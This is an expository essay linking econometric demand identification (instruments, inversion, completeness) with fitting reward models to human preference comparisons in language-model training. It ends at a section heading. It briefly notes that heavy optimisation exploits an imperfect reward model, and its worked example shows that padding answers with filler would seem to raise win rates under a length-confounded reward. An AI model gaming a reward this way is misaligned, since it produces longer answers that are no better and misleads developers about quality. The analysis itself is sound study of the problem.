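# Inferring Preferences from Choices When Features Are Confounded: Demand Identification and Learning from Human Feedback

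## Choices, observed features and unobserved quality

Inferring preferences from choices means working out how much people value different features by looking at what they choose. Economists use purchases to estimate how far sales would fall if a price rose. Steven Berry and Philip Haile note in *Foundations of Demand Estimation* that the answers to most questions about market power depend on this. Developers of language models use comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers fit a scoring model to those marks, then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

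Demand estimation and learning from human feedback both have to deal with confounded features, which the analyst observes and which are correlated with quality that the analyst does not observe. Economists call these features endogenous. Price is one example. Shoppers can see things about a coat that are missing from the economist's data, such as how well it hangs, and well-made coats tend to cost more. Expensive coats may therefore sell well even though nobody enjoys paying more. The length of an answer can be confounded in the same way. Raters can see whether an answer deals with the question properly, and careful answers tend to be longer, so long answers may win even if raters find the length tiresome. By convention, p stands for the confounded feature and ξ, the Greek letter xi, for the unobserved quality.

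### Random utility

The usual starting point is a model in which each person attaches a number, a utility, to every option on offer and takes the option with the highest number. The analyst cannot see these numbers, so the model splits each one in two:

utility of option i = vᵢ + εᵢ

Here vᵢ is the part shared by everyone with the same recorded characteristics, such as age or income, and εᵢ is the part specific to the individual chooser. Daniel McFadden turned this into a practical method in the early 1970s and shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his work on choice. In Access Magazine, he recalled building on psychological work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

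According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychological interpretation treats individual choice as inherently probabilistic, whereas McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know. McFadden's interpretation is the useful one here because it raises the question of what the analyst is missing and whether it is related to what was recorded.

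To get choice probabilities out of the model, one has to say how ε varies from person to person. McFadden assumed that it follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail to the right), independently for each option. The probability of choosing option i is then

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

which is the logit model. The general formula multiplies every v by a constant, and the constant is larger when ε varies less. Setting it to one, as here, fixes the unit of utility. If it grew without limit, everybody would choose the option with the highest v, and the fully predictable consumer of the older textbooks would be back.

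With only two options, the formula implies that the log-odds of choosing the first, log(P/(1 − P)), equal v₁ − v₂. If v₁ exceeds v₂ by one unit, 73% of people choose the first option. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this two-option version in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons, and machine-learning researchers know it as the Bradley–Terry model. Its assumption is stronger than it looks, because log-odds must add up along a chain, and people's actual choices may not fit that pattern. For example, if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, the model requires A to beat C by 6 to 1.

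Unobserved quality, ξ, belongs in v. A coat that hangs well does so for every shopper, so ξ is the same for all of them, whereas ε differs from one shopper to the next. In the simplest case vᵢ = βpᵢ + ξᵢ, where pᵢ is the confounded feature and β is its effect on utility. Averaging over thousands of people removes ε but not ξ.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. A developer takes a language model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it to imitate good answers. Good answers are expensive to write, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, so the developer next collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks raters which is better. A reward model fitted to those comparisons gives any answer a score. Finally, the developer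 adjusts the language model to raise the expected score, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version, because heavy optimisation will exploit an imperfect reward model's weaknesses.

The fitting step is Bradley–Terry with one change. A chess federation could give each player a free-standing rating, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so the reward r(x, y) is a function of the prompt x and the answer y. The developer looks for the function that makes the observed choices most probable, which means maximising the average of

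log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

over the data, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns log-odds back into a probability. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The features themselves usually come from inside a language model. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. No single number in such a list is labelled "length" or "correctness", and the weights can pick up either.

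In their running example, from the PRISM dataset, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer, more cautious and more polite, so we can't tell from this choice alone which of these qualities led to the preference.

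Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the shift can even vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons can therefore reveal how much better one answer is than another, in units set by the spread of ε, but not whether either answer is good. This is mostly harmless for training, because the developer wants the best available answer to each prompt, and adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change which one is best.

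### Identification, prediction and the effect of a change

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward differences are identified but reward levels are not. Estimation concerns how close one can get to a quantity's value with the data at hand. Hiring more raters improves an estimate but cannot identify a quantity that the comparisons leave undetermined.

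Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls identification the defining challenge of econometrics. The challenge is to determine whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations. Reinforcement-learning researchers have traditionally worried about this less because they can generate whatever variation they want in a simulator. Human feedback falls between these two cases, since developers control which answers raters see but not how raters judge them.

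Whether confounding is a problem depends on the question. One question is how likely an answer is to win, given that it is longer than the other. Another is whether an answer would win more often if somebody made it longer and changed nothing else. The first is usually written P(Y | X) and the second P(Y | do(X)), where "do" marks an intervention. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in placing them on different rungs of a ladder, because observations alone cannot in general answer the second kind of question without assumptions about what causes what. A confounded feature may be an excellent predictor of which answer wins, but changing it may not have the effect that the prediction suggests.

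The classic illustration is a fish market. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, works through records that Kathryn Graddy collected at the Fulton market in New York, covering the price and quantity of whiting that one dealer sold on 111 days in 1991 and 1992. A regression of log quantity on log price has a slope of −0.54, so a day with a 10% higher price saw roughly 5% less fish sold. It is tempting to take this as the buyers' response to price. But the price was high on some days because many buyers had turned up, and on others because the boats had brought in little. If the two kinds of disturbance are unrelated, the regression slope is

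(demand slope × supply variance + supply slope × demand variance) / (supply variance + demand variance)

where the variances are those of the unobserved day-to-day shifts in each curve. Demand slopes down and supply slopes up, so the answer can land anywhere between them. *Labour by Design*, a review of work by Card, Angrist and Imbens, calls it (*Labour by Design*, 2022) "a hard-to-interpret mixture of the two".

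An instrument, written z, can deal with this confounding. It is a variable that moves the confounded feature, is unrelated to unobserved quality, and affects choice only through that feature. The last requirement is called the exclusion restriction. Graddy used the weather at sea on the preceding days. Storms make fish harder to catch, which raises the price, and there is no obvious reason for high waves on Monday to change how much whiting a buyer wants on Wednesday at a given price. On stormy days the average log price was 0.34 higher and the average log quantity 0.36 lower. Dividing the quantity difference by the price difference gives the slope of demand, which Imbens puts at −1.08 (the rounded figures give −1.06), twice as steep as the regression line.

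That estimate has a standard error of 0.46, so the fish data do not by themselves prove the regression wrong. The case for the instrument rests mainly on an understanding of how prices form, and also on exclusion, which the analyst has to argue for. If the same storms kept buyers at home, the ratio would combine the effect of their absence with their response to price. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) traces the method to Philip Wright, who used weather to estimate demand in an appendix to a 1928 book.

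Feedback on language models is confounded in the same way. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive human votes between answers of different lengths. This is good evidence that length predicts votes, but it is equally consistent with raters liking length itself and with their liking something that tends to come with it. Length and quality can be almost inseparable. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge the quality of written work, the longer output was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of cases. *What Wins a Vote* (2026), which analyses votes on a French comparison site, finds the same ambiguity in formatting. The votes there could mean that presentation sways users whatever the content, or that stronger models set out better answers more clearly.

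### A worked example

An invented example shows how a regression can get even the sign wrong. Take a large number of response pairs. For each pair, let p be the length of the first answer minus the length of the second, in some convenient unit, and let ξ be the first answer's lead in quality. Suppose that the log-odds of raters choosing the first answer are

log-odds = −0.2p + ξ

so that raters dislike length. Add one unit to the first answer, change nothing else, and its log-odds fall by 0.2. Suppose also that length differences arise as

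p = z + ξ

where z and ξ are independent and each has variance 1. Better answers come out longer because they have more to say, and z is an unrelated nudge to length, such as a randomly drawn difference in the target lengths given to the language model.

An analyst who sees only the log-odds and the lengths will probably regress one on the other. The slope is the covariance of log-odds and p divided by the variance of p. The variance of p is 2, and its covariance with ξ is 1, which gives

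slope = −0.2 + 1/2 = +0.3

The coefficient on length is +0.3 because each extra unit of length comes with half a unit of quality on average, which adds 0.5, while the length itself subtracts 0.2. This coefficient is valid for prediction, since someone who knew only which answer was longer would do well to bet that it would be preferred.

Suppose a developer relies on the regression slope and pads every answer with one unit of filler. We can see the effect by comparing each padded answer with its unpadded version, since padding both answers in a pair would leave p unchanged. Filler adds no quality, so ξ is zero in these pairs, the true log-odds are −0.2, and the padded answers win 45% of the time. The regression slope implies log-odds of +0.3 and a win rate of 57%.

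With z in hand the analyst can repeat Graddy's calculation. The covariance of the log-odds with z is −0.2, because ξ is independent of z and drops out. The covariance of p with z is 1. So

Cov(log-odds, z) / Cov(p, z) = −0.2

which is the true effect.

More data would not have fixed the regression. Suppose z and ξ are normally distributed, and imagine a second world in which length adds 0.3 to the log-odds, while the remaining quality has variance 0.5 and is unrelated to length. In both worlds, the log-odds have variance 0.68, length has variance 2, and their covariance is 0.6. If the averages also match, the log-odds and length have the same joint normal distribution in both worlds. The effect of length is therefore not identified from these two variables, and the analyst could not tell whether padding helps or hurts, however many further pairs were collected. Observing z distinguishes the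 worlds, since each unit of z would raise the log-odds by 0.3 in the second world instead of lowering them by 0.2. The second world could still fit the data if z were related to quality or affected raters other than through length. The data cannot exclude these possibilities, so the analyst has to rely on the assumptions about the instrument.

The example uses straight lines for convenience. Berry and Haile do not need them, but they instead require conditions called inversion (different levels of quality must produce different choice shares) and completeness (the instruments must vary richly enough to determine a whole curve). Two other assumptions in the example are harder to accept. The first is that raters see ξ and respond to it, but a factual error that nobody notices does not affect the log-odds. The second is that each pair has enough raters to measure its log-odds, but in practice,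 as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe, often at most one user scores each pair.

### Four positions

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic. The disagreement is over what to do about it, and it comes down to roughly four positions.

- Use instruments: find or create something that plays the part of z, such as the randomly assigned response templates that Fokoué suggests, and take the ratio of covariances.
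- Randomise the responses, so that the feature of interest has no link with quality to begin with, a course in keeping with the targeted interventions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend for collecting preference data.
- Adjust for known features by measuring them and holding them fixed in the statistical model, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does for votes on the Arena comparison site with thirteen response features and a score for accuracy.
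- Accept that choices do not reveal values, on the ground that raters may prefer answers that are no better by the standard that matters, as in the medical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), where the winning answers were longer without being safer.

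## How Berry and Haile identify demand from market data

The fish market had one product and one price, but in most markets several products compete, and the price of each affects the sales of the others. Economists who study cars or breakfast cereals usually work from a table with one row per product per market, where a market is a place and period in which all buyers face the same products at the same prices. Each row gives the product's share of purchases, its price and a few characteristics, such as a car's weight or horsepower, but not its unobserved quality, ξ.

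### The logit case

Steven Berry showed in 1994 that the logit model turns such a table into a linear regression. Suppose there are J products, plus the option of buying none of them, which has the number 0 and a utility of zero. Let w be a characteristic unrelated to unobserved quality, and let the shared part of utility be vⱼ = βwⱼ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ. The logit formula gives product j a share of exp(vⱼ)/(1 + Σₖ exp(vₖ)), and the outside option a share of 1 over the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator, and taking logs gives

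ln sⱼ − ln s₀ = βwⱼ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ

If 50% of shoppers buy nothing, 30% buy product 1, and 20% buy product 2, then v is −0.51 for product 1 and −0.92 for product 2. The economist can calculate these values directly from the shares, and ξ becomes the error term of an ordinary regression.

Least squares still gives the wrong α, because price is correlated with that error term. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, describe this as the differentiated-products version of the old problem of simultaneous supply and demand. The correlation would exist even if better products cost no more to make. Gandhi and Nevo (2021), in *Empirical Models of Demand and Supply in Differentiated Products Industries*, give a general pricing equation for competing firms. For a firm with one product and logit demand it reduces to

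pⱼ = marginal costⱼ + 1/(α(1 − sⱼ))

Firms see how appealing their products are and set prices accordingly. Higher unobserved quality raises a product's share, and a higher share raises its markup. With α equal to 1, a product with 20% of the market has a markup of 1.25, and one with 50% has a markup of 2. A cost shifter unrelated to ξ corrects the regression, since α is the only coefficient on an endogenous variable.

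The logit model has a worse defect, which instruments cannot fix. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes imagine a market in which a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have equal shares. When the price of a BMW goes up, the model predicts that equal numbers of former BMW buyers will switch to each. To avoid this, they let the weight on each characteristic differ between consumers (these weights are called random coefficients), so that people who like large cars switch to other large cars.

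Shares are then averages of logit formulas over the whole range of tastes. Nobody can solve for v by hand, but for any given spread of tastes, exactly one set of v's reproduces the shares, and a computer can find it. The spread itself is also unknown, however. Lu and Shimizu (2025) explain in *Estimating Discrete Choice Demand Models with Sparse Market–Product Shocks* that each share adds one equation but also one unknown ξ, which leaves no equations to determine the taste parameters. Different spreads of tastes can therefore fit the same shares perfectly, with different values of ξ. Economists use instruments to choose between these spreads, ruling out any whose implied ξ is related to the instruments.

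### Replacing the formula with an unknown function

This raises an awkward question about two decades of applied work. If the economist chose the logit formula and the bell-shaped distribution of tastes for convenience, how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the formula? Berry and Haile (2014), in *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data*, answer it by dropping the formula. They write

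s = σ(δ, p), with δⱼ = wⱼ + ξⱼ

where s, δ and p are lists with one entry per product, and σ is an unknown function. Other observed characteristics may enter σ in any way at all, so the argument can hold them fixed and ignore them. Price is not part of δ. (Many papers on demand use δ for what appears above as v, which does include price.)

The remaining restriction is that w and ξ affect choice only through their sum. An earlier draft, *Identification of Discrete Choice Demand From Market Level Data* (Berry and Haile, 2009), explains that this gives unobserved quality a unit, which it otherwise lacks, because one more unit of ξ changes a product's sales exactly as much as one more unit of w. The standard random-coefficients model satisfies the restriction if at least one characteristic, which can then serve as w, has the same weight for everybody. This rules out horsepower, for example, if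 some drivers care about it and others don't.

The economist has to assume little else. Compiani (2018) points out in *Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Products Markets* that σ need not come from people choosing their best option. Shoppers may overlook some products or react more strongly to losses than to gains, as long as the shares still depend on δ and p in a way that can be inverted.

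### Inversion

Inverting the logit formula took one line of algebra. When σ is unknown, the economist needs another reason to believe that two different sets of indices never produce the same shares at the same prices. *Connected Substitutes and Invertibility of Demand* (Berry, Gandhi and Haile, 2011) provides one, a condition called connected substitutes.

It has two parts. First, when some products improve, the remaining options, including buying nothing (the outside option), must not gain customers in total. This is a mild requirement where each person picks a single option, because whatever one option gains the others must lose. Second, a chain of substitution must link every product to the outside option, so that no group of products exchanges customers only among themselves. For example, an improved luxury car may attract nobody who would otherwise have gone without a car, but it takes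 buyers from mid-range cars, an improved mid-range car takes buyers from cheap ones, and an improved cheap car attracts people who would not have bought one.

To see why this is enough, suppose that two different sets of indices, δ and δ′, gave identical shares. At least one product must have a higher index in one of the sets, say δ′. Moving from δ to δ′ improves the group of products whose index is higher under δ′ and nothing else, so the options outside the group cannot gain customers as a whole. They must lose some, because at least one product in the group takes customers from outside it. The group's total share therefore rises, which contradicts the assumption that the shares were identical.

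Without the chain, two products could trade customers only with each other. If both improved by the same amount, no one would switch, so the shares would identify only the difference between the two indices, much as pairwise comparisons identify only differences in reward. Zero shares are also a problem, because a product that nobody buys could get worse without changing the data.

Berry's 1994 version assumed that every product competes directly with every other, that shares change smoothly, and that utility is linear in ξ. The later result needs none of these assumptions. The ordinary market of luxury, mid-range and cheap cars violates the first one, because luxury cars don't compete directly with cheap ones.

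### The moment condition and the proof

Inversion guarantees that a function σ⁻¹ exists which turns shares and prices back into indices. It does not reveal what the function is. For that, Berry and Haile use the fact that σ⁻¹(s, p) equals w + ξ. Let Z stand for instruments for price, with capital letters for quantities that vary across markets, and assume that unobserved quality averages zero at every combination of W and Z. Then

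E[σ⁻¹(S, P) − W | W, Z] = 0

This gives a test that any proposed inverse must pass. We apply the candidate function to the shares and prices of every market to get the indices it implies, then group the markets that have the same w and z. In every group, the average implied index must equal w. The true inverse passes this test, but we still need to determine whether any other function does.

Suppose that some other function g passes as well. Subtracting one condition from the other leaves

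E[σ⁻¹(S, P) − g(S, P) | W, Z] = 0

so the difference between the two functions averages zero at every value of w and z. Completeness, a condition that Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced to this kind of problem in 2003, says that the only function of the endogenous variables with this property is zero itself. The endogenous variables here are S and P. So the difference is zero, g is the true inverse, and the proof is over.

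Once σ⁻¹ is known, subtracting w from σ⁻¹(s, p) gives the unobserved quality of every product in every market, and inverting σ⁻¹ gives σ. To predict the effect of a price rise in a particular market, the economist keeps that market's δ, changes p, and uses σ to calculate the new shares. This works only for combinations of quality and price that occur somewhere in the data. The theorem assumes no functional form, so it can't be used to predict shares at prices far outside the observed range.

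The argument is short because most of the result follows from assuming completeness. Berry and Haile give a second argument, which treats demand and supply as simultaneous equations and builds the answer directly from variation in costs and demand. It replaces completeness with assumptions about how firms behave. In the 2009 draft, the corresponding result needed cost shifters that vary over a very wide range.

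### Why J products need about 2J instruments

The inverse σ⁻¹(S, P) has 2J endogenous arguments, because the J shares depend on ξ just as the J prices do. One instrument for each price is therefore not enough. A cost shifter moves shares only by moving prices, so it cannot separate the two. Identification also requires instruments that move shares while prices stay fixed.

An invented example shows that the problem remains even when price is not confounded at all. There is one product, a regulator sets its price to 1 or 2 by lottery, and the log-odds of buying are δ − p. The economist has no w, and knows only that δ averages zero at each price. The true inverse is log-odds + p. Now consider the candidate

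p × (log-odds + p)

which equals δ when the price is 1 and 2δ when the price is 2. It averages zero at both prices, so it passes the same test as the truth. Yet the two functions disagree about what a price change would do. Take a market with δ = 1 and a price of 1, where half the consumers buy. If the price goes to 2, the true share falls to 27%. The candidate predicts 18%.

Exogenous variation in w lets the economist reject the false candidate. Among markets where w is 1, the implied index should average 1 at either price, but the candidate's index averages 2 when the price is 2. Here w does not affect prices. It shifts demand by a known amount at each price, so the economist can tell that the candidate's units are wrong at the higher price.

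A stronger assumption, that δ is fully independent of price, would also have ruled out this candidate, because its index is twice as spread out at the higher price. With several products, independence is generally not enough to rule out every wrong candidate. If the indices of two products are independent standard normal variables, rotating the pair by an angle that depends on prices produces a new pair with the same joint distribution at every price. Independence therefore rules out none of these rotations, though connected substitutes would exclude some of them.

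*Nonparametric Identification of Demand without Exogenous Product Characteristics* (Borusyak, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates this count as J instruments "for the prices" and another J "for the shares". The w's are the instruments for the shares. A market with ten soft drinks would need ten cost shifters that move the ten prices separately, and ten exogenous characteristics.

The count falls if price enters the index. Suppose that δⱼ = ξⱼ − pⱼ, with quality measured in money and any w held fixed, and that price affects choice in no other way. The inverse is then a function of shares alone, and the condition becomes

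E[σ⁻¹(S) + P | Z] = 0

Two solutions can now differ only by a function of the J shares, so J instruments for price can be enough. The example of answer length had this form, which is why a single z sufficed. But this form requires the strong assumption that a $1,000 discount is worth the same amount of quality to every shopper, rich or poor. Most of the literature since 1995 has tried to avoid that assumption.

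The plain logit model goes further by specifying that the inverse depends on shares through ln sⱼ − ln s₀, which leaves only a price coefficient to find. Economists who assume more about the shape of demand can therefore use fewer instruments. Berry and Haile (2024), in *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data*, show that sufficiently rich data on individual consumers also reduce the number required, so that only the J prices need instruments.

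### Where the instruments come from

Cost shifters are the natural instruments for price. A change in the exchange rate raises or lowers the cost of selling imported cars, and it has no obvious connection with how well a particular model handles. The exclusion restriction can still fail. A currency crisis in the importing country may make buyers poorer while raising the cost of imports, or a manufacturer may respond to expensive steel by building a flimsier car.

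A more common difficulty is that suitable cost shifters are scarce. Many costs, such as wages or fuel, move all the prices in a market together, but J prices require J separate sources of variation. Firms tend to keep product-specific costs private.

As instruments for the shares, economists have mostly used the characteristics of competing products, often called BLP instruments after Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes. These characteristics help to predict a product's price as well as its share, because competition affects markups. Gandhi and Nevo illustrate this with Timothy Bresnahan's study of the American car market of the mid-1950s. When firms compete, similar cars from rival firms have low markups because each has a close substitute, while a car without one can have a higher markup.

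The moment condition can fail because firms choose what to sell. If a manufacturer knows that a region likes its brand for reasons missing from the data, it may send its best-equipped models there, and its competitors may stay away or send their own best-equipped models. Characteristics are then related to ξ. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes acknowledged this problem in 1995, describing their instruments as resting on "a strong assumption" about observed and unobserved characteristics. They thought it a natural place to start and expected later work to relax it.

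How plausible the assumption is depends on timing. Car makers fix a model's weight and engine years before they set its price, so these characteristics cannot depend on this year's surprises in demand, but they can depend on anything the designers already knew about the car's appeal. The assumption is therefore more plausible for surprises than for lasting differences in quality, and ξ contains both. Another problem is practical, because the characteristics of national products hardly vary between cities. If every market has the same ten drinks, the sugar content of a drink's rivals is the same everywhere.

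### Completeness in numbers

Completeness sounds like a technicality, but it fails easily. To see how, go back to fish and let demand be any curve instead of a straight line. *Testing Exogeneity in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Models* (2026) sets out the general model, in which an outcome equals an unknown function of an endogenous variable plus an error that averages zero at every value of the instrument. Here the outcome is the quantity sold, the endogenous variable is the price, and the instrument is the weather. Suppose that the price takes three values, with these probabilities:

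| Weather | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Stormy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose also that buyers want an average of 10 crates at the low price, 8 at the middle price and 6 at the high price. The economist sees average sales of 8.6 crates in calm weather and 7.4 in storms. These two averages give the economist two equations, but the average demand at each of the three prices is unknown.

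A function that equals 3 at the low price, −7 at the middle price and 3 at the high price averages 1.5 − 2.1 + 0.6 = 0 in calm weather and 0.6 − 2.1 + 1.5 = 0 in storms. Adding any multiple of this function to the true demand leaves both averages unchanged, so the result fits the data as well as the true demand does. Completeness therefore fails, and demand is not identified. Adding the whole function gives demand of 13, 1 and 9 crates, which looks absurd, but adding a tenth of it gives 10.3, 7.3 and 6.3, which looks reasonable.

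The weather is a good instrument by the usual standard. If the three prices are 1, 2 and 3, the average price rises from 1.7 in calm weather to 2.3 in storms. An economist who assumed that demand is a straight line could identify it with this instrument alone, because adding any nonzero multiple of (3, −7, 3) would make the line bend. Assuming only that people never buy more at a higher price would narrow demand at the middle price to between 6.6 and 9.4 crates.

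The data do not identify demand because the middle price has the same probability, 0.3, in both kinds of weather. If there were a third kind, windy but not stormy, the probabilities of the three prices might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The troublesome function would then average 0.9 − 3.5 + 0.6 = −2, so adding it to demand would change average sales on windy days. The true curve predicts 8.2 crates on those days and the absurd one predicts 6.2. The three kinds of weather would give three independent equations, so the three unknowns would have a single solution and demand would be identified.

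The same arithmetic shows how a weak instrument magnifies measurement error. Suppose the windy-day probabilities had been 0.35, 0.31 and 0.34. Completeness would still hold, since the function averages −0.1 instead of zero. If the economist measures average sales on windy days with an error of 0.01 crates and everything else exactly, the estimate at the middle price is off by 0.035 crates under the original probabilities and by 0.7 crates under the new ones. The theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, because unlimited data would remove the error in both.

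Real prices and shares take a continuum of values, so an instrument with finitely many values gives finitely many equations for infinitely many unknowns. Completeness therefore cannot hold without further restrictions on the curve. With J products, the instruments must produce rich joint variation in 2J variables.

### Whether anyone can check it

In the fish example, the economist can check completeness by estimating nine probabilities and testing whether the rows of the table are linearly independent. With continuous variables, no such check exists in general. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2013) conclude in *On the Testability of Identification in Some Nonparametric Models With Endogeneity* that, under weak assumptions about the distribution of the data, no test of completeness can have power greater than its size. A test with at most a 5% chance of indicating completeness when completeness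 fails also has at most a 5% chance of indicating it when completeness holds, so it is no better than ignoring the data and declaring completeness at random 5% of the time.

We cannot verify completeness from a finite sample, because every distribution that satisfies it has others arbitrarily close to it that do not. Suppose we divide the range of prices into intervals too narrow for the sample to resolve. The instrument changes how often the price falls in each interval, but all prices within an interval are equally likely. A function that is positive in one half of each interval and equally negative in the other half then averages zero at every value of the instrument, so completeness fails. With this sample, we could not distinguish the distribution from one that satisfies completeness, and the same construction works for any larger sample if we make the intervals narrower.

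Demand curves are unlikely to have microscopic saw-teeth, and ruling them out helps. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) notes a test by Joachim Freyberger for a restricted form of completeness, and another test for a particular kind of additive model. Borusyak and colleagues regard completeness as a requirement on the strength of the variation in the data, with little economic content of its own. That seems right, but the variation in demand data is often weak.

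### What happens to estimates

Lu and Shimizu fitted a simple random-coefficients model to the same American car data six times, changing only the instruments. They estimated the following average own-price elasticities (the percentage change in a car's sales when its price rises by 1%).

| Instruments | Average elasticity | Estimated spread in price sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | −4.35 | 0 |
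| Characteristics of the firm's other cars and of rivals | −4.40 | 0 |
| Last year's price | −1.29 | 0.21 |
| Last year's characteristics | −2.48 | 0 |
| Last year's price, using year-to-year changes | −1.65 | 0.39 |
| Last year's characteristics, using year-to-year changes | −0.77 | 0 |

These differences greatly affect conclusions about market power. A single-product firm maximises profit when its margin, as a share of price, equals one over the size of its elasticity. At the average elasticities, that margin is about 23% in the first two rows and 78% in the third. At an elasticity of −0.77, every price increase would raise profit, so no price maximises it. In four of the six cases, the estimates also implied that all buyers are equally sensitive to price, which removes part of the reason for using random coefficients.

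Lu and Shimizu link the pattern to known problems with weak instruments, but some of it may come from invalid instruments instead. A car with good unmeasured quality last year probably still has it this year, so last year's price is likely to be correlated with this year's ξ. This bias would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The exchange-rate and characteristics instruments have different weaknesses but give nearly the same elasticity, which is mildly reassuring. The model was deliberately simplified, so the table is better evidence that the estimates are fragile than of the true elasticity of demand for cars.

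The pattern is similar for soft drinks. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) reports estimates for ten drinks in 50 American media markets, without cost-side instruments. The price coefficient is −13.5 in the plain logit model and between −42 and −44 when tastes can vary. The instruments also differ between the models, so one cannot attribute the whole difference to either change. The coefficients are at best marginally statistically significant.

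The theorem's moment condition requires average unobserved quality to be zero at every value of the instruments, but the usual estimator checks only a few weighted averages across those values. In *Conditional-Moment Estimation and Inference in the BLP Model*, Jin and Xie (2026) construct a two-product market where the full condition has one solution and the usual estimator has two, even though price is exogenous and the weights are theoretically optimal. The market is artificial (one of its three prices is −4), so the example doesn't show that this failure is common. Jin and Xie recommend estimating directly from the full condition.

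Compiani did something close to this without assuming a formula for demand, using sales of strawberries in Californian grocery stores. The method suited a small product category because the number of things to estimate grows quickly with the number of products. Compared with this flexible estimate, a standard random-coefficients model substantially overstated how much of a tax on organic strawberries shops would pass on to customers, because price sensitivity rose faster with price than the standard formula allowed. Dropping the formula, as Berry and Haile's theorem permits, can therefore change a practical answer, at least when there is plenty of data and only a few products.

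When no believable instruments exist, the economist has to restrict something else, and Lu and Shimizu propose restricting ξ. If more than half the products in each market share the same level of unobserved quality, market shares identify tastes without instruments. In their yogurt data, the estimated departures from this common level matched store promotions that they had deliberately left out of the model. This is good evidence for the assumption in supermarkets, where only a few brands are on promotion in a given week. The assumption is harder to believe for cars, because nearly every model differs in styling and reliability.

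## Demand identification with individual data and with endogenous characteristics

Economists can also use fewer instruments if they have micro data, which record who bought what. Many surveys and shop records provide such data, showing each product's share among, say, forty-year-olds with middle incomes as well as its share of the whole market. These data help because everyone in a market faces the same products at the same prices, with the same unobserved quality ξ. If older shoppers in a town buy more of a product than younger ones, a difference in ξ cannot be the reason.

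Let c stand for a consumer's recorded attributes. In their 2024 paper, Berry and Haile replace the index w + ξ with

δⱼ = gⱼ(c) + ξⱼ

and write the shares among consumers with attributes c as s = σ(δ, p). Both g and σ are unknown functions. Product characteristics can enter either function in any way, so the argument holds them fixed. The main restriction is that the index is separable, meaning that ξ adds the same amount to it whatever the consumer's attributes. A hidden improvement that appealed only to the young would violate this.

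The method needs at least J attributes for J products. They must vary continuously, and different combinations of them must produce different indices. No attribute has to belong to a particular product. Berry and Haile give the example of an election between R and D in which people may also abstain. Age, income and education shift support for both parties at once, and campaign spending can play the part of price. The attributes can even be related to ξ, since the economist compares people within a market, where ξ does not vary. (Raters who judge the same response pair are in a similar position.)

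### The three steps

The first step is to find g. For example, a product might have the same price in two towns. In the first town, 50% of consumers with c = 10 buy it, as do 60% of those with c = 12. In the second town, where ξ is lower, 50% of consumers with c = 20 buy it, as do 60% of those with c = 24. At a given price, raising the share of buyers from 50% to 60% always takes the same increase in the index. So g must rise as much between 10 and 12 as between 20 and 24, and the economist can learn this without knowing ξ in either town.

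With many towns, the economist can link such comparisons into a chain that covers the whole range of c. Berry and Haile do this with derivatives, which lets them handle J products at once. The index has no natural unit or zero, so they fix both at an arbitrary starting point. The chain then gives g everywhere else.

The second step separates price from ξ. Suppose that every town has some group of consumers of whom exactly half buy, and let c* be that group's attribute. By inversion, the index that produces a share of one half depends only on the price. Call it f(p). Then

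g(c*) = f(p) − ξ

The left-hand side is known from the first step. The right-hand side is an unknown function f of price plus an error, as in the fish market, so an instrument for price identifies f if completeness holds. Each town's ξ then follows by subtraction.

Suppose, for example, that f is linear, and that towns with low delivery costs have an average price of 2 and an average g(c*) of 1.4, while towns with high delivery costs have averages of 3 and 2.2. Since ξ averages zero in both groups, each extra unit of price raises the required index by 0.8, and f(p) = 0.8p − 0.2. In a town where the price is 2.5, half the consumers buy when the index is 1.8. If the consumers who buy half the time have g = 1.5, the town's ξ is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3.

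Once ξ is known, the economist can compare towns with the same ξ but different prices and see how the shares at each c change. This gives the response to price with product characteristics held at their actual values. The third step also assumes that product characteristics are unrelated to ξ, so comparing towns where these characteristics differ identifies the effects of the characteristics too.

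### The common choice probability condition

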